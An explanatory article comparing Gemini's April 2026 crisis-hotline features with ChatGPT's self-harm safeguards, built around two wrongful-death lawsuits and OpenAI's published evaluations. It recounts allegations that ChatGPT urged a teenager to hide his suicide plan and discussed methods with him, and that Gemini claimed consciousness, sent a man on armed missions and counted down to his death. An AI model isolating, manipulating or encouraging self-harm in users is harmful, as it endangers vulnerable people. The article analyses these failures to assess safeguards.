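# Google's April 2026 crisis features in Gemini compared with OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT

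## Why did Google and OpenAI add crisis features to their chatbots?

A reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, or find a local helpline elsewhere through findahelpline.com.

Google sells Gemini and OpenAI sells ChatGPT as general assistants for work such as writing, research and coding, but people also talk to them about loneliness, strange beliefs and thoughts of suicide. OpenAI began announcing new safeguards for those conversations in August 2025. Google announced its own for Gemini on 7 April 2026, including a panel that connects a user to a crisis hotline with one touch.

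Each announcement followed a death and a lawsuit. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The families' allegations rest largely on chat logs they found after the deaths.

### How a chatbot replies, and where a safeguard can sit

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word and adding it to the text. The model bases its predictions on the conversation so far, instructions from the company that the user does not see and, in some products, notes saved from earlier chats. It is first trained on an enormous amount of text. The company then trains it further, using examples and ratings to make good replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

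A chatbot's input includes the earlier messages in a conversation, so one that has written as a confidant or lover for weeks is likely to keep doing so. Training can add to this tendency. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and a model that learns from their ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

A company can place a safeguard in the model's training, in a classifier that monitors the conversation, on the screen, or with people outside the conversation.

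According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. This training makes a bad reply less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the likelihood can change as a conversation gets longer.

A classifier is a separate program that sorts messages or conversations into categories, such as "possible self-harm". It usually produces a score, and the company chooses both the threshold that triggers an action and the action itself, such as blocking the reply, showing a hotline number, alerting a person or ending the chat. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more messages from novelists and worried friends.

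A chatbot company can display a hotline panel or a reminder to take a break alongside the model's replies. Ordinary software can keep a panel on the screen however far the conversation has drifted. A hotline number inside a reply is less reliable because it appears only if the model produces it. In August 2025, ChatGPT gave its referrals within its replies, and OpenAI described them as "built into model behavior".

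Unlike software, hotline counsellors, trained company reviewers, parents, friends and emergency services can phone or visit a user in danger. But they have to learn of the danger first, and telling them takes away some of the user's privacy. At the time of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to hurt others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

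### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by his parents, alleges that by late autumn he was writing to ChatGPT about anxiety, loneliness and a lack of feeling after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people find comfort in the same thought.

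The parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources and then continuing when he asked for more. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. The parents allege that ChatGPT correctly identified the injuries but continued the conversation. He died on 11 April 2025.

The parents also allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people who could have helped him. After he wrote that he was close to his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that the brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden and to let the chat be the first place where anyone really saw him. Days before his death, the parents say, it offered to help him write a suicide note.

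Their lawyers paired this account with counts that they attribute to OpenAI's own systems:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
- Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

Even if OpenAI had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have acted on 23 of the flagged messages, or about 6%. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text and certain images.

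However, the last image Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint. Earlier photographs had shown wounds, which software can recognise from the picture alone, but the meaning of the last one depended on months of earlier messages. If the complaint reports it accurately, the score illustrates how a classifier that judges each item separately can detect hundreds of less urgent signs and miss the most urgent one.

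The family later added allegations about how OpenAI trained and instructed ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT at first refused outright when a user raised self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that rule with guidance to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint calls the new guidance contradictory because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. It also alleges that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, after which Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

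The timing does not prove that the February change caused the rise, because his condition was worsening over the same weeks. A flat refusal is also not clearly the safer rule, since it withholds dangerous information but turns away someone who may have told nobody else. It is harder to design a chatbot that keeps such a person talking without going along with the plan.

In OpenAI's first public reply, a spokesperson said the company was saddened by Adam's death, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). In a post the same day, which did not name Adam, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation lengthens. It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that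 violates its own rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that content it meant to block had sometimes got through, usually because a classifier had underrated how serious it was. These admissions describe the kind of failure the Raines allege, but do not confirm any particular message in Adam's chats.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas lived in Jupiter, Florida, and ran daily operations at his father's debt-relief business. He and his wife were estranged, but he had no documented history of mental health problems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), he started using Gemini for everyday tasks, such as help with writing, about two months before he died.

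The fullest news account, *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026), is by a Wall Street Journal columnist who read chat transcripts as well as the suit. It traces the alleged change to Gemini Live, the spoken version of the chatbot, which Gavalas told was "way too real". He upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose voice feature responds to emotion in the user's speech. He named the chatbot Xia, and it began calling him its husband.

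Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini then helped a delusion grow. Gemini allegedly convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love and that he had to lead a war to free it from captivity, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. It also allegedly told him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Such claims cut a person off from the relatives most likely to question them.

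Gavalas asked Gemini whether he was in a role-playing experience so realistic that the player could no longer tell whether it was a game. Gemini allegedly answered no and, according to Gizmodo, treated his doubt as a "dissociation response" that he should overcome.

The suit alleges that in September 2025 Gemini sent Gavalas on missions near Miami International Airport to obtain a robotic body for it. He told the chatbot that he had gone, armed, to intercept a truck that never came. The addresses were real, and his family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, believes this made the fiction more convincing. After a last mission failed on 1 October, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that they could be together only if he left his physical life and became a digital being. The transcripts that Jargon describes include a countdown to his death. Gavalas wrote repeatedly that he was afraid and worried about his family,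 and Gemini suggested that he leave them letters and videos. He died on 2 October.

Google responded on the day of the filing with *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*. The company offered sympathy to the family and wrote that its models generally perform well in such conversations but "are not perfect". It also wrote that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that he was talking to an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The Miami Herald reported that a Google representative also described the exchanges as fantasy role-play.

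News accounts differ on what the father alleges about the hotline. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that the suit claims Gemini never referred Gavalas to one. If the suit does claim this, the transcripts contradict it. Jargon found that Gemini told him to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times in the final conversation. She also found that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and at other times tried to end the conversation. The scenario resumed each time. Earlier on the day of the last referrals, Gemini had written to him about "the finish line".

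It is less clear whether Gemini detected the danger. Enterprise AI World reports that Gemini allegedly activated no safety tools. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the complaint also accuses Google of failing to intervene during the seven weeks before the death. A failure to intervene could mean that the software did not detect the danger, or that it did but no action followed.

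### Missed detection and continued reinforcement

The two cases involve different kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. In a missed detection, a person is in danger but no safeguard responds, because the classifier scores the message too low or the model mistakes a real plan for fiction. Better classifiers, lower thresholds, and software that considers the whole conversation instead of one message can help.

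In continued reinforcement, the system shows the user a hotline number, but the chatbot's next reply agrees with, elaborates on or encourages the same despair or false belief. A more sensitive classifier adds little here because the system has already detected the danger. The company has to change what the model writes afterwards, end the conversation, or bring in another person.

The Raines mainly allege that ChatGPT kept reinforcing Adam's suicidal thoughts. They say OpenAI's software flagged his messages hundreds of times and ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, but the conversation continued until his death. Their complaint describes only one clear missed detection, when the software scored his final image 0% for self-harm risk.

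Joel Gavalas alleges both failures. His lawyers claim that Google's safeguards did not respond to a suicidal man and that Google built Gemini to "treat user distress as a storytelling opportunity rather than a safety crisis" (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2026). Google's reply addresses only the first claim. If Gemini referred the man to a hotline many times, it detected the crisis at least some of the time. But those referrals came in the same relationship in which Gemini was allegedly counting down to his death. Proof of more referrals would weaken the claim that Google's safeguards missed the crisis, but would also make it harder to explain why Gemini kept resuming the story.

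Delusion also makes detection harder. Someone who expects to wake up in another world may sound excited and never mention wanting to die, so a classifier that checks for despair could miss the danger. Google described the chats as role-play, but many users want a chatbot to stay in character and come to no harm, so the text alone may not show whether a user is playing or delusional. OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in August 2025, when it wrote that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. It gave the example of a user who says he is invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might take this for play, the company wrote, and "subtly reinforce it" by asking curious questions.

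### The companies' stated reasons

OpenAI implied that the deaths were why it spoke when it did. It wrote that it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to do so at once. A week later, the company promised a 120-day effort to launch further protections, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Some of the work predated the lawsuit. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5, which it had released earlier that August, gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than the model Adam had used.

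A Google spokesman said the April announcement was unrelated to the Gavalas suit, according to the Miami Herald's *Gemini AI bot in South Florida suicide will be ‘updated,’ Google says*. Work on the features may have begun before the suit, since a company can hardly design, review and test them from nothing in the five weeks between the suit and the announcement. Edelson called the announcement "a shameless, self-serving response". In KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, experts said that without federal regulation in the United States, court rulings seem to be the most effective way to get technology companies to act. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which also represented the Raines when they first sued, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

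Google's April measures, whatever prompted them, address both kinds of failure that the Gavalas suit alleges. Google promised a hotline panel that stays available for the rest of the conversation once it appears, and said it had trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs.

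## What did Google announce on 7 April 2026, and what did ChatGPT already have?

Google announced a faster way to reach a crisis hotline from Gemini and money for hotlines, and briefly described how it trains Gemini to respond to distress. According to Google, only one of the product features was new, and it built on a panel that Gemini already had. ChatGPT already had parental controls that let OpenAI warn a parent about a teenager's safety, while Gemini had no such warning. But adults using ChatGPT could not choose someone for OpenAI to notify until Trusted Contact launched in May.

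Megan Jones Bell, Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, and Laurie Richardson, its vice president for trust and safety, wrote the announcement, *An update on our mental health work* (2026). They called some measures new or redesigned and others existing, and gave no date for the rest. Engadget pointed out in *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* that they did not mention the Gavalas lawsuit.

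### The help panels

The "Help is available" module appears when a conversation suggests the user may need mental health information. Bell and Richardson call it "redesigned" and write that Google developed it with clinical experts. They present the one-touch interface as new. It appears when Gemini recognises a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, and lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline, or open its website.

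Before the update, Gemini already showed a "Help is available" module in suicide and self-harm crises, with resources such as a hotline or a crisis text line, according to The Verge's *Gemini is making it faster for distressed users to reach mental health*. The Verge called the update "really more of a redesign". It seems that this module used to cover the most serious conversations and that Google has now given those a separate, simpler panel. According to Tolomia (2026) in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, the redesigned module is for conversations about mental health without signs of an immediate crisis.

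Gemini could also give a correct hotline number before the redesign, at least when a user asked for one. In December 2025 Hart, a London reporter, told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate local numbers at the first attempt (*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*). Both also gave suitable numbers when he used software that made him appear to be in other countries.

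For a user who asks plainly for help, the redesign mainly saves effort, which can still matter. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist Hart interviewed, said that people in acute distress may not have the "cognitive bandwidth" to work through obstacles and may give up. She recommended a few clickable local links offering text, phone or chat, which is close to what Google built. However, Google has not published figures on whether more people contact a hotline with the new panel than with the old one.

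Google promised to keep the hotline option available for the rest of the conversation once the interface is "activated". Tolomia took this to mean that the panel stays after the user engages with it. Engadget noticed an option to dismiss the panel in Google's picture of it. Google did not explain what stays on the screen if the user dismisses the panel. The promise covers only the current conversation, so a user who opens a new chat may have to show signs of danger again before the panel returns.

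### How Google trains Gemini to respond

The post is vaguest about timing when it describes Gemini's replies. Bell and Richardson write that Google's teams are "focused on" connecting users with human support and designing responses that encourage people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm. They add that Google has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs but to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". For example, if a user wrote that federal agents were following him, Gemini might acknowledge that he was frightened without agreeing that he was being followed.

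Engadget reported these as changes to Gemini's responses, but in its post Google does not call them new, say when the training began, or name the versions of Gemini that received it. A month earlier, responding to the Gavalas suit, a Google spokesperson had told Bloomberg Government that "Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm". Google had therefore claimed to design Gemini against such replies before the April announcement. Without a date or a comparison between versions, an outsider can't tell how much the training changed.

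Google chose to keep the conversation going when a user is in crisis. Bell told the health news site STAT that simply shutting a conversation down "could do more harm than good", according to HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026). She wants Gemini to act as a "bridge" to real-world help. Because the conversation continues, Gemini's training has to prevent the kind of reinforcement that Gavalas's father alleges.

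### Protections for minors

Bell and Richardson describe the protections for younger users as "existing". These include persona protections, which keep Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human, limits on language that simulates intimacy, and safeguards against encouraging bullying. Google had not given details of the companion rules before 7 April, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google* (2026). Google's *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit* adds that nobody can turn off the company's extra content safeguards for users under 18.

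Parents had reason to doubt Gemini's earlier protections. In September 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Gemini's teen version high risk in its *AI Risk Assessment*. It concluded that the teen version lacked mental health supports and protected teenagers inconsistently. Google did not respond to the assessment in its April post.

The persona protections apply only to minors, so they would not have covered Gavalas. CTV News reports that his father's suit seeks to ban AI systems from presenting themselves as sentient, with no exception for adults. The suit also seeks to make Google have Gemini end conversations that involve self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The April measures come close to meeting the request for referrals, but Google chose to let conversations that involve self-harm continue.

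### The money

Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, promised $30 million over three years, an average of $10 million a year worldwide, to help hotlines serve more people. Making a hotline easier to reach helps little if nobody is free to answer, so the grants address a problem that no change to Gemini can fix.

Google also expanded a partnership with ReflexAI, a company whose software lets people practise difficult conversations with a simulated person in distress. Google provides $4 million in direct funding and builds Gemini into ReflexAI's training tools. Technical specialists called Google.org Fellows work unpaid on Prepare, ReflexAI's platform for designing these exercises.

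This part of the money pays for training, much of it for people who don't work at hotlines. The first priority partners, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving, work on mental health in schools. ReflexAI says the programme will run for several years and include more than a hundred other organisations. It also says teams that use its software cut the time needed to prepare new staff by more than 75%, but that figure doesn't measure whether people in crisis get better help.

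News reports differ on whether the $4 million is part of the $30 million. Tolomia lists it among the initiatives that the $30 million pays for, while CTV News reports it as a separate commitment. Google's wording allows either reading.

Google does not appear to have published a list of the hotlines that have received money since April. In July 2026, ReflexAI's *Empowering World-Changing Organizations* still invited organisations to register their interest in the training programme and named no recipients.

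Google.org has given more detail about a different fund, its U.S. digital wellbeing fund for children and teenagers, which it increased to more than $50 million in June 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Expanding our U.S. digital wellbeing fund*). Active Minds (2026), a mental health non-profit, received $5 million from Google.org for a programme to reach 100,000 students in 154 high schools. Neither announcement describes this as hotline money, so neither is evidence that Google has spent any of the $30 million.

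### What Google left out

Bell and Richardson gave no test results for any of the measures, and did not report how often Gemini recognises a person in crisis, how often it shows a panel to someone who is in no danger, or how many users have seen one. In October 2025, OpenAI had published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis and how often its models respond as its own rules require. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but critics could question its figures, whereas for Gemini they have only a description of what Google intended.

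In the post, Google also did not name the clinical experts or the guidelines they followed. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, told KQED he wanted proof that chatbot companies use clinically validated guidelines. He also asked who makes the decision in a crisis, and how. Google did not say whether a person ever reviews a conversation that Gemini recognises as a crisis.

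Google also did not list the countries where the panels work. Its help pages describe availability only for Google Search, which has its own hotline panels. In dozens of countries, people who search for terms related to suicide see links to crisis services, according to Google's mental health page. Google provides these links with partners such as ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines. The help page for Search says crisis information appears only where Google partners with a recognised local service. Neither page covers Gemini, but if its panels depend on the same partnerships, users in some countries will not see them.

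It is also unclear which products have the new panels, because the April post refers only to "Gemini". Gemini is the name of both a chatbot and the family of models behind it. Google also uses those models in other products, such as AI Mode, a feature of Google Search that answers questions in a chat.

This gap became more important in November 2026, when the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google. They allege that the girl, called Emma in the complaint, planned her suicide and funeral with AI Mode on a school laptop. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, according to AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers allege that by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with AI Mode, and that Google never alerted her parents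 or the school. The school's monitoring software flagged a document she was writing, and her parents stepped in.

Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims, and it says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. The case shows how a child could reach a Google chatbot after her school had blocked the Gemini app. It doesn't show whether the new panels would have appeared in AI Mode, because the school gave its warning three weeks before the April announcement.

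### Google's later changes

Google does not appear to have announced another change to Gemini's crisis panels for all users between April and early December 2026. Its later measures concern children and schools.

In the week of the Emma lawsuit, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools by default for schools. AFP reports that the change did not include the AI features in Search. According to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), a Google executive told The New York Times that the company could not let schools turn off AI in Search altogether because the two are "deeply integrated".

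Google also appears to be working on alerts for parents. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (2026) reported finding unreleased text in the Google app for Android that tells a child a parent "will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". Gemini could not report such chats to parents at the time, and Google may never release the feature. Schenck suggested that telling children about the alerts might stop some of them from mentioning self-harm. He also found signs of new time limits for children.

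### What ChatGPT had on 7 April

OpenAI had already been sending safety notifications since the autumn of 2025 to parents who link their account to a teenager's through parental controls. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), the company promised to add a trusted contact feature for adults "soon". It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, in which it had admitted its safeguards could weaken.

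The table lists both companies' main measures. Google has not published a start date for its older module or its rules for minors.

| Date | Company | Measure | Status on 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Google | Earlier "Help is available" module and rules for minors | In place |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, with fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies by OpenAI's measurements | In place |
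| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | In place |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Further training to recognise and respond to distress | In place |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | In place |
| 7 April 2026 | Google | Redesigned module, one-touch interface and $30 million for hotlines | Announced that day |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Trusted Contact | Promised in February |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Safety summaries, which carry earlier signs of danger into a later chat | Came later |
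| June 2026 | Google | Digital wellbeing fund raised to more than $50 million | Came later |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Came later |
| November 2026 | Google | AI tools off by default for schools | Came later |
| November 2026 | Google | Alerts to parents about self-harm | Still unreleased in November |

On the day of Google's announcement, the companies differed most in whether they could alert someone other than the user in a crisis. Gemini could direct a user of any age to a hotline, but the user had to make the contact. ChatGPT could also direct users to hotlines, and OpenAI could warn a parent if the family had linked its accounts. OpenAI added a similar alert for adult users in May, but four months later Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that it was hard to find.

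## How does each chatbot recognise that a user is in danger?

OpenAI says it recognises users in danger by training ChatGPT to notice distress, running classifiers over the replies, moving sensitive messages to a different model, and carrying warning signs from one conversation into the next. It has also published test results, but most measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies rather than how many people in danger it notices. Google has disclosed much less. It says it trains Gemini to recognise a crisis, but its April announcement gave no method, threshold or error rate.

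### Training the model to notice distress

The model that writes ChatGPT's replies does some of the detecting itself. If it has learned to treat a message as a possible sign that the user is in danger, it replies differently without a separate program having to flag the message.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to recognise users in danger. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating different models' replies. OpenAI uses the guides to train its models and to track their performance, so if the guides leave out a warning sign, the tests may not reveal the gap.

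In the same update, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. For example, a user who asks for help with a goodbye letter to his sister, without saying he wants to die, may be suicidal or may be moving abroad, so the model has to judge from the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, in which the model helps as far as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous part instead of refusing the whole request. This makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets part of an answer.

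### Classifiers that block replies

OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and automatically blocks any reply they detect as going against the model's safety training. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that these protections were stronger for minors and logged-out users, and that it blocked self-harm images for everyone.

A classifier can catch a harmful reply that the model's training failed to prevent, but it works best when the reply is plainly dangerous by itself. Instructions for self-harm are fairly easy to recognise. A warm reply that encourages someone to keep a problem from their family is much harder to recognise, since the same words could be harmless in another conversation. After OpenAI found that its classifiers had underrated some content, it promised to adjust the thresholds, but it did not publish the thresholds.

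### Moving sensitive messages to another model

ChatGPT has a router, software that chooses between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. A week after the Raines sued the company, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when the system detected signs of acute distress, the router would send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

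By the end of September 2025, OpenAI was testing rerouting on a wider range of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The router chooses a model for each message, so the switch is temporary. ChatGPT names the active model if asked. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the switch isn't otherwise obvious.

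Rerouting can use a low threshold because a false alarm does little harm. Someone who is sad about a break-up gets a more careful model for a message or two. But some users had deliberately chosen their model, and Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from them. The replacement model also has to work from the same conversation, including anything harmful the previous model wrote.

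### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It did not explain why, but the way language models work suggests several reasons.

A model learns safe behaviour from examples. If most of those examples are short, it has had little practice at staying safe after hundreds of messages. A chatbot also tends to continue in the role set by its earlier messages, so a hotline referral from long ago may have little influence. Its replies can also become unsafe gradually, with each going only slightly further than the last. And a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it may no longer see the earliest warning signs.

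A classifier that scores each message separately avoids this drift only because it does not use earlier messages. This lack of context could explain the 0% risk score that, according to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's software gave Adam's last image.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported progress and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. It had tested them on long conversations based on real situations, which it selected because they were likely to make a model fail. Its later tests, which use a different method, gave less consistent results.

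### Safety summaries

A longer memory within one conversation doesn't help if the user starts a new one, so OpenAI introduced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, but only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

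Suppose a user writes on Monday that she can't go on, and on Wednesday opens a new chat with a question that would normally be harmless. ChatGPT would probably just answer if it had no context from Monday, but with a summary of that earlier chat it can withhold risky details, try to calm the situation or suggest that she contact someone.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should use it. The company said it keeps summaries "only for a limited time" and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In the announcement, it did not specify how long it keeps them or whether users can read or delete them.

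The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't seem to cover a delusion with no sign of any of these, which matters for cases like that of Jonathan Gavalas, who allegedly came to believe, weeks before he died, that Gemini was conscious.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error can affect later conversations. If a summary records a novelist's plot as her own plan, ChatGPT may mistake her later questions for signs of danger. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without summaries.

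The same announcement reported gains in safe replies on difficult test conversations:

- In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.
- Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

These gains all come from OpenAI's own tests, not from real conversations, and they appear to be relative. A 50% gain would then mean that the rate of safe replies rose by half, not that half of all replies were safe. OpenAI left out the starting rates, but a rate that rises by half can't have started above two-thirds, or it would now exceed 100%. So before the update, ChatGPT must have failed in at least a third of the long self-harm tests, and it may have failed in far more.

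### What the October 2025 tests measured

OpenAI gave more detail about an earlier evaluation. After updating ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, the company tested the update in three ways.

OpenAI first ran the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and software graded the replies. The new version had a compliance rate of 91%, compared with 77% for the version from August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply, so neither rate describes everyday use.

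OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) separates two kinds of difficult conversation. (A system card is a company's report on its tests of a model.) Compliance with the rules rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about the intent to self-harm and from 80.5% to 89.0% in conversations about instructions for self-harm. About one reply in nine in the second group still broke the rules. Language models graded these replies too.

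Clinicians then judged 630 replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine used. This is again a relative figure without a starting rate, so it could mean a fall from 40% to about 19%, or from 10% to about 5%.

Across self-harm, delusion and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The tests are still useful for measuring large changes, such as a fall of 52%, but a difference of a few points between two models is hard to interpret.

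OpenAI also estimated from real conversations that replies falling short of its standard on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common. Real conversations are better evidence than artificial ones in one respect, because nobody selected them for difficulty. But OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, and if its software overlooks a person in danger, a bad reply to that person may not be counted.

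All three results therefore mainly measure what ChatGPT writes. A bad reply could mean that the model failed to detect the danger, or that it detected the danger but responded badly. OpenAI did not report what share of users in danger its systems detect.

### Scores since May 2026

OpenAI's newer system cards include a test designed for long conversations. A program plays a user in distress and adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies to draw out a bad one. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a conversation with a high score can still contain a harmful reply.

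The table shows the self-harm scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August.

| Model | Score in the May card | Score in the August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 85.2% |
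| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | – | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | – | 91.1% |

The scores don't rise with every new model. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers, the share of messages that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

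GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in the May card but 83.9% in the August card. OpenAI warns that it changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, and that an older model's score may come from a later version of that model. Scores are therefore comparable only within one card. Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant's May score with GPT-5.6 Sol's August score would show almost no change, but the August card shows a clear improvement from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol.

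OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards in ChatGPT. That isolates the effect of training, but the scores don't measure how often a classifier would have blocked the bad replies.

The AI commentator Zvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm show only whether the model violated policy. A reply can comply with policy without helping the user.

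In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a test that measures detection more directly. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI ran the test with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set. The model also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated self-harm conversations. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors.

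### What Google discloses about Gemini

Google's April post contains very little about detection. Bell and Richardson wrote that the company had been training Gemini "to help recognize" when someone may be in an acute mental health situation. They wrote that the "Help is available" module appears when a conversation "might signal" a need for information. This wording suggests a lower threshold than for the one-touch interface, but they did not specify either threshold.

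Google also did not explain in the post whether the model itself or a separate classifier brings up the panel. It did not say whether the software considers the whole conversation or mainly the latest message, or whether it takes signs from an earlier chat into account.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for the evaluation approach and safety policies. That card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), dates from November 2025, five months before Google announced the new panels.

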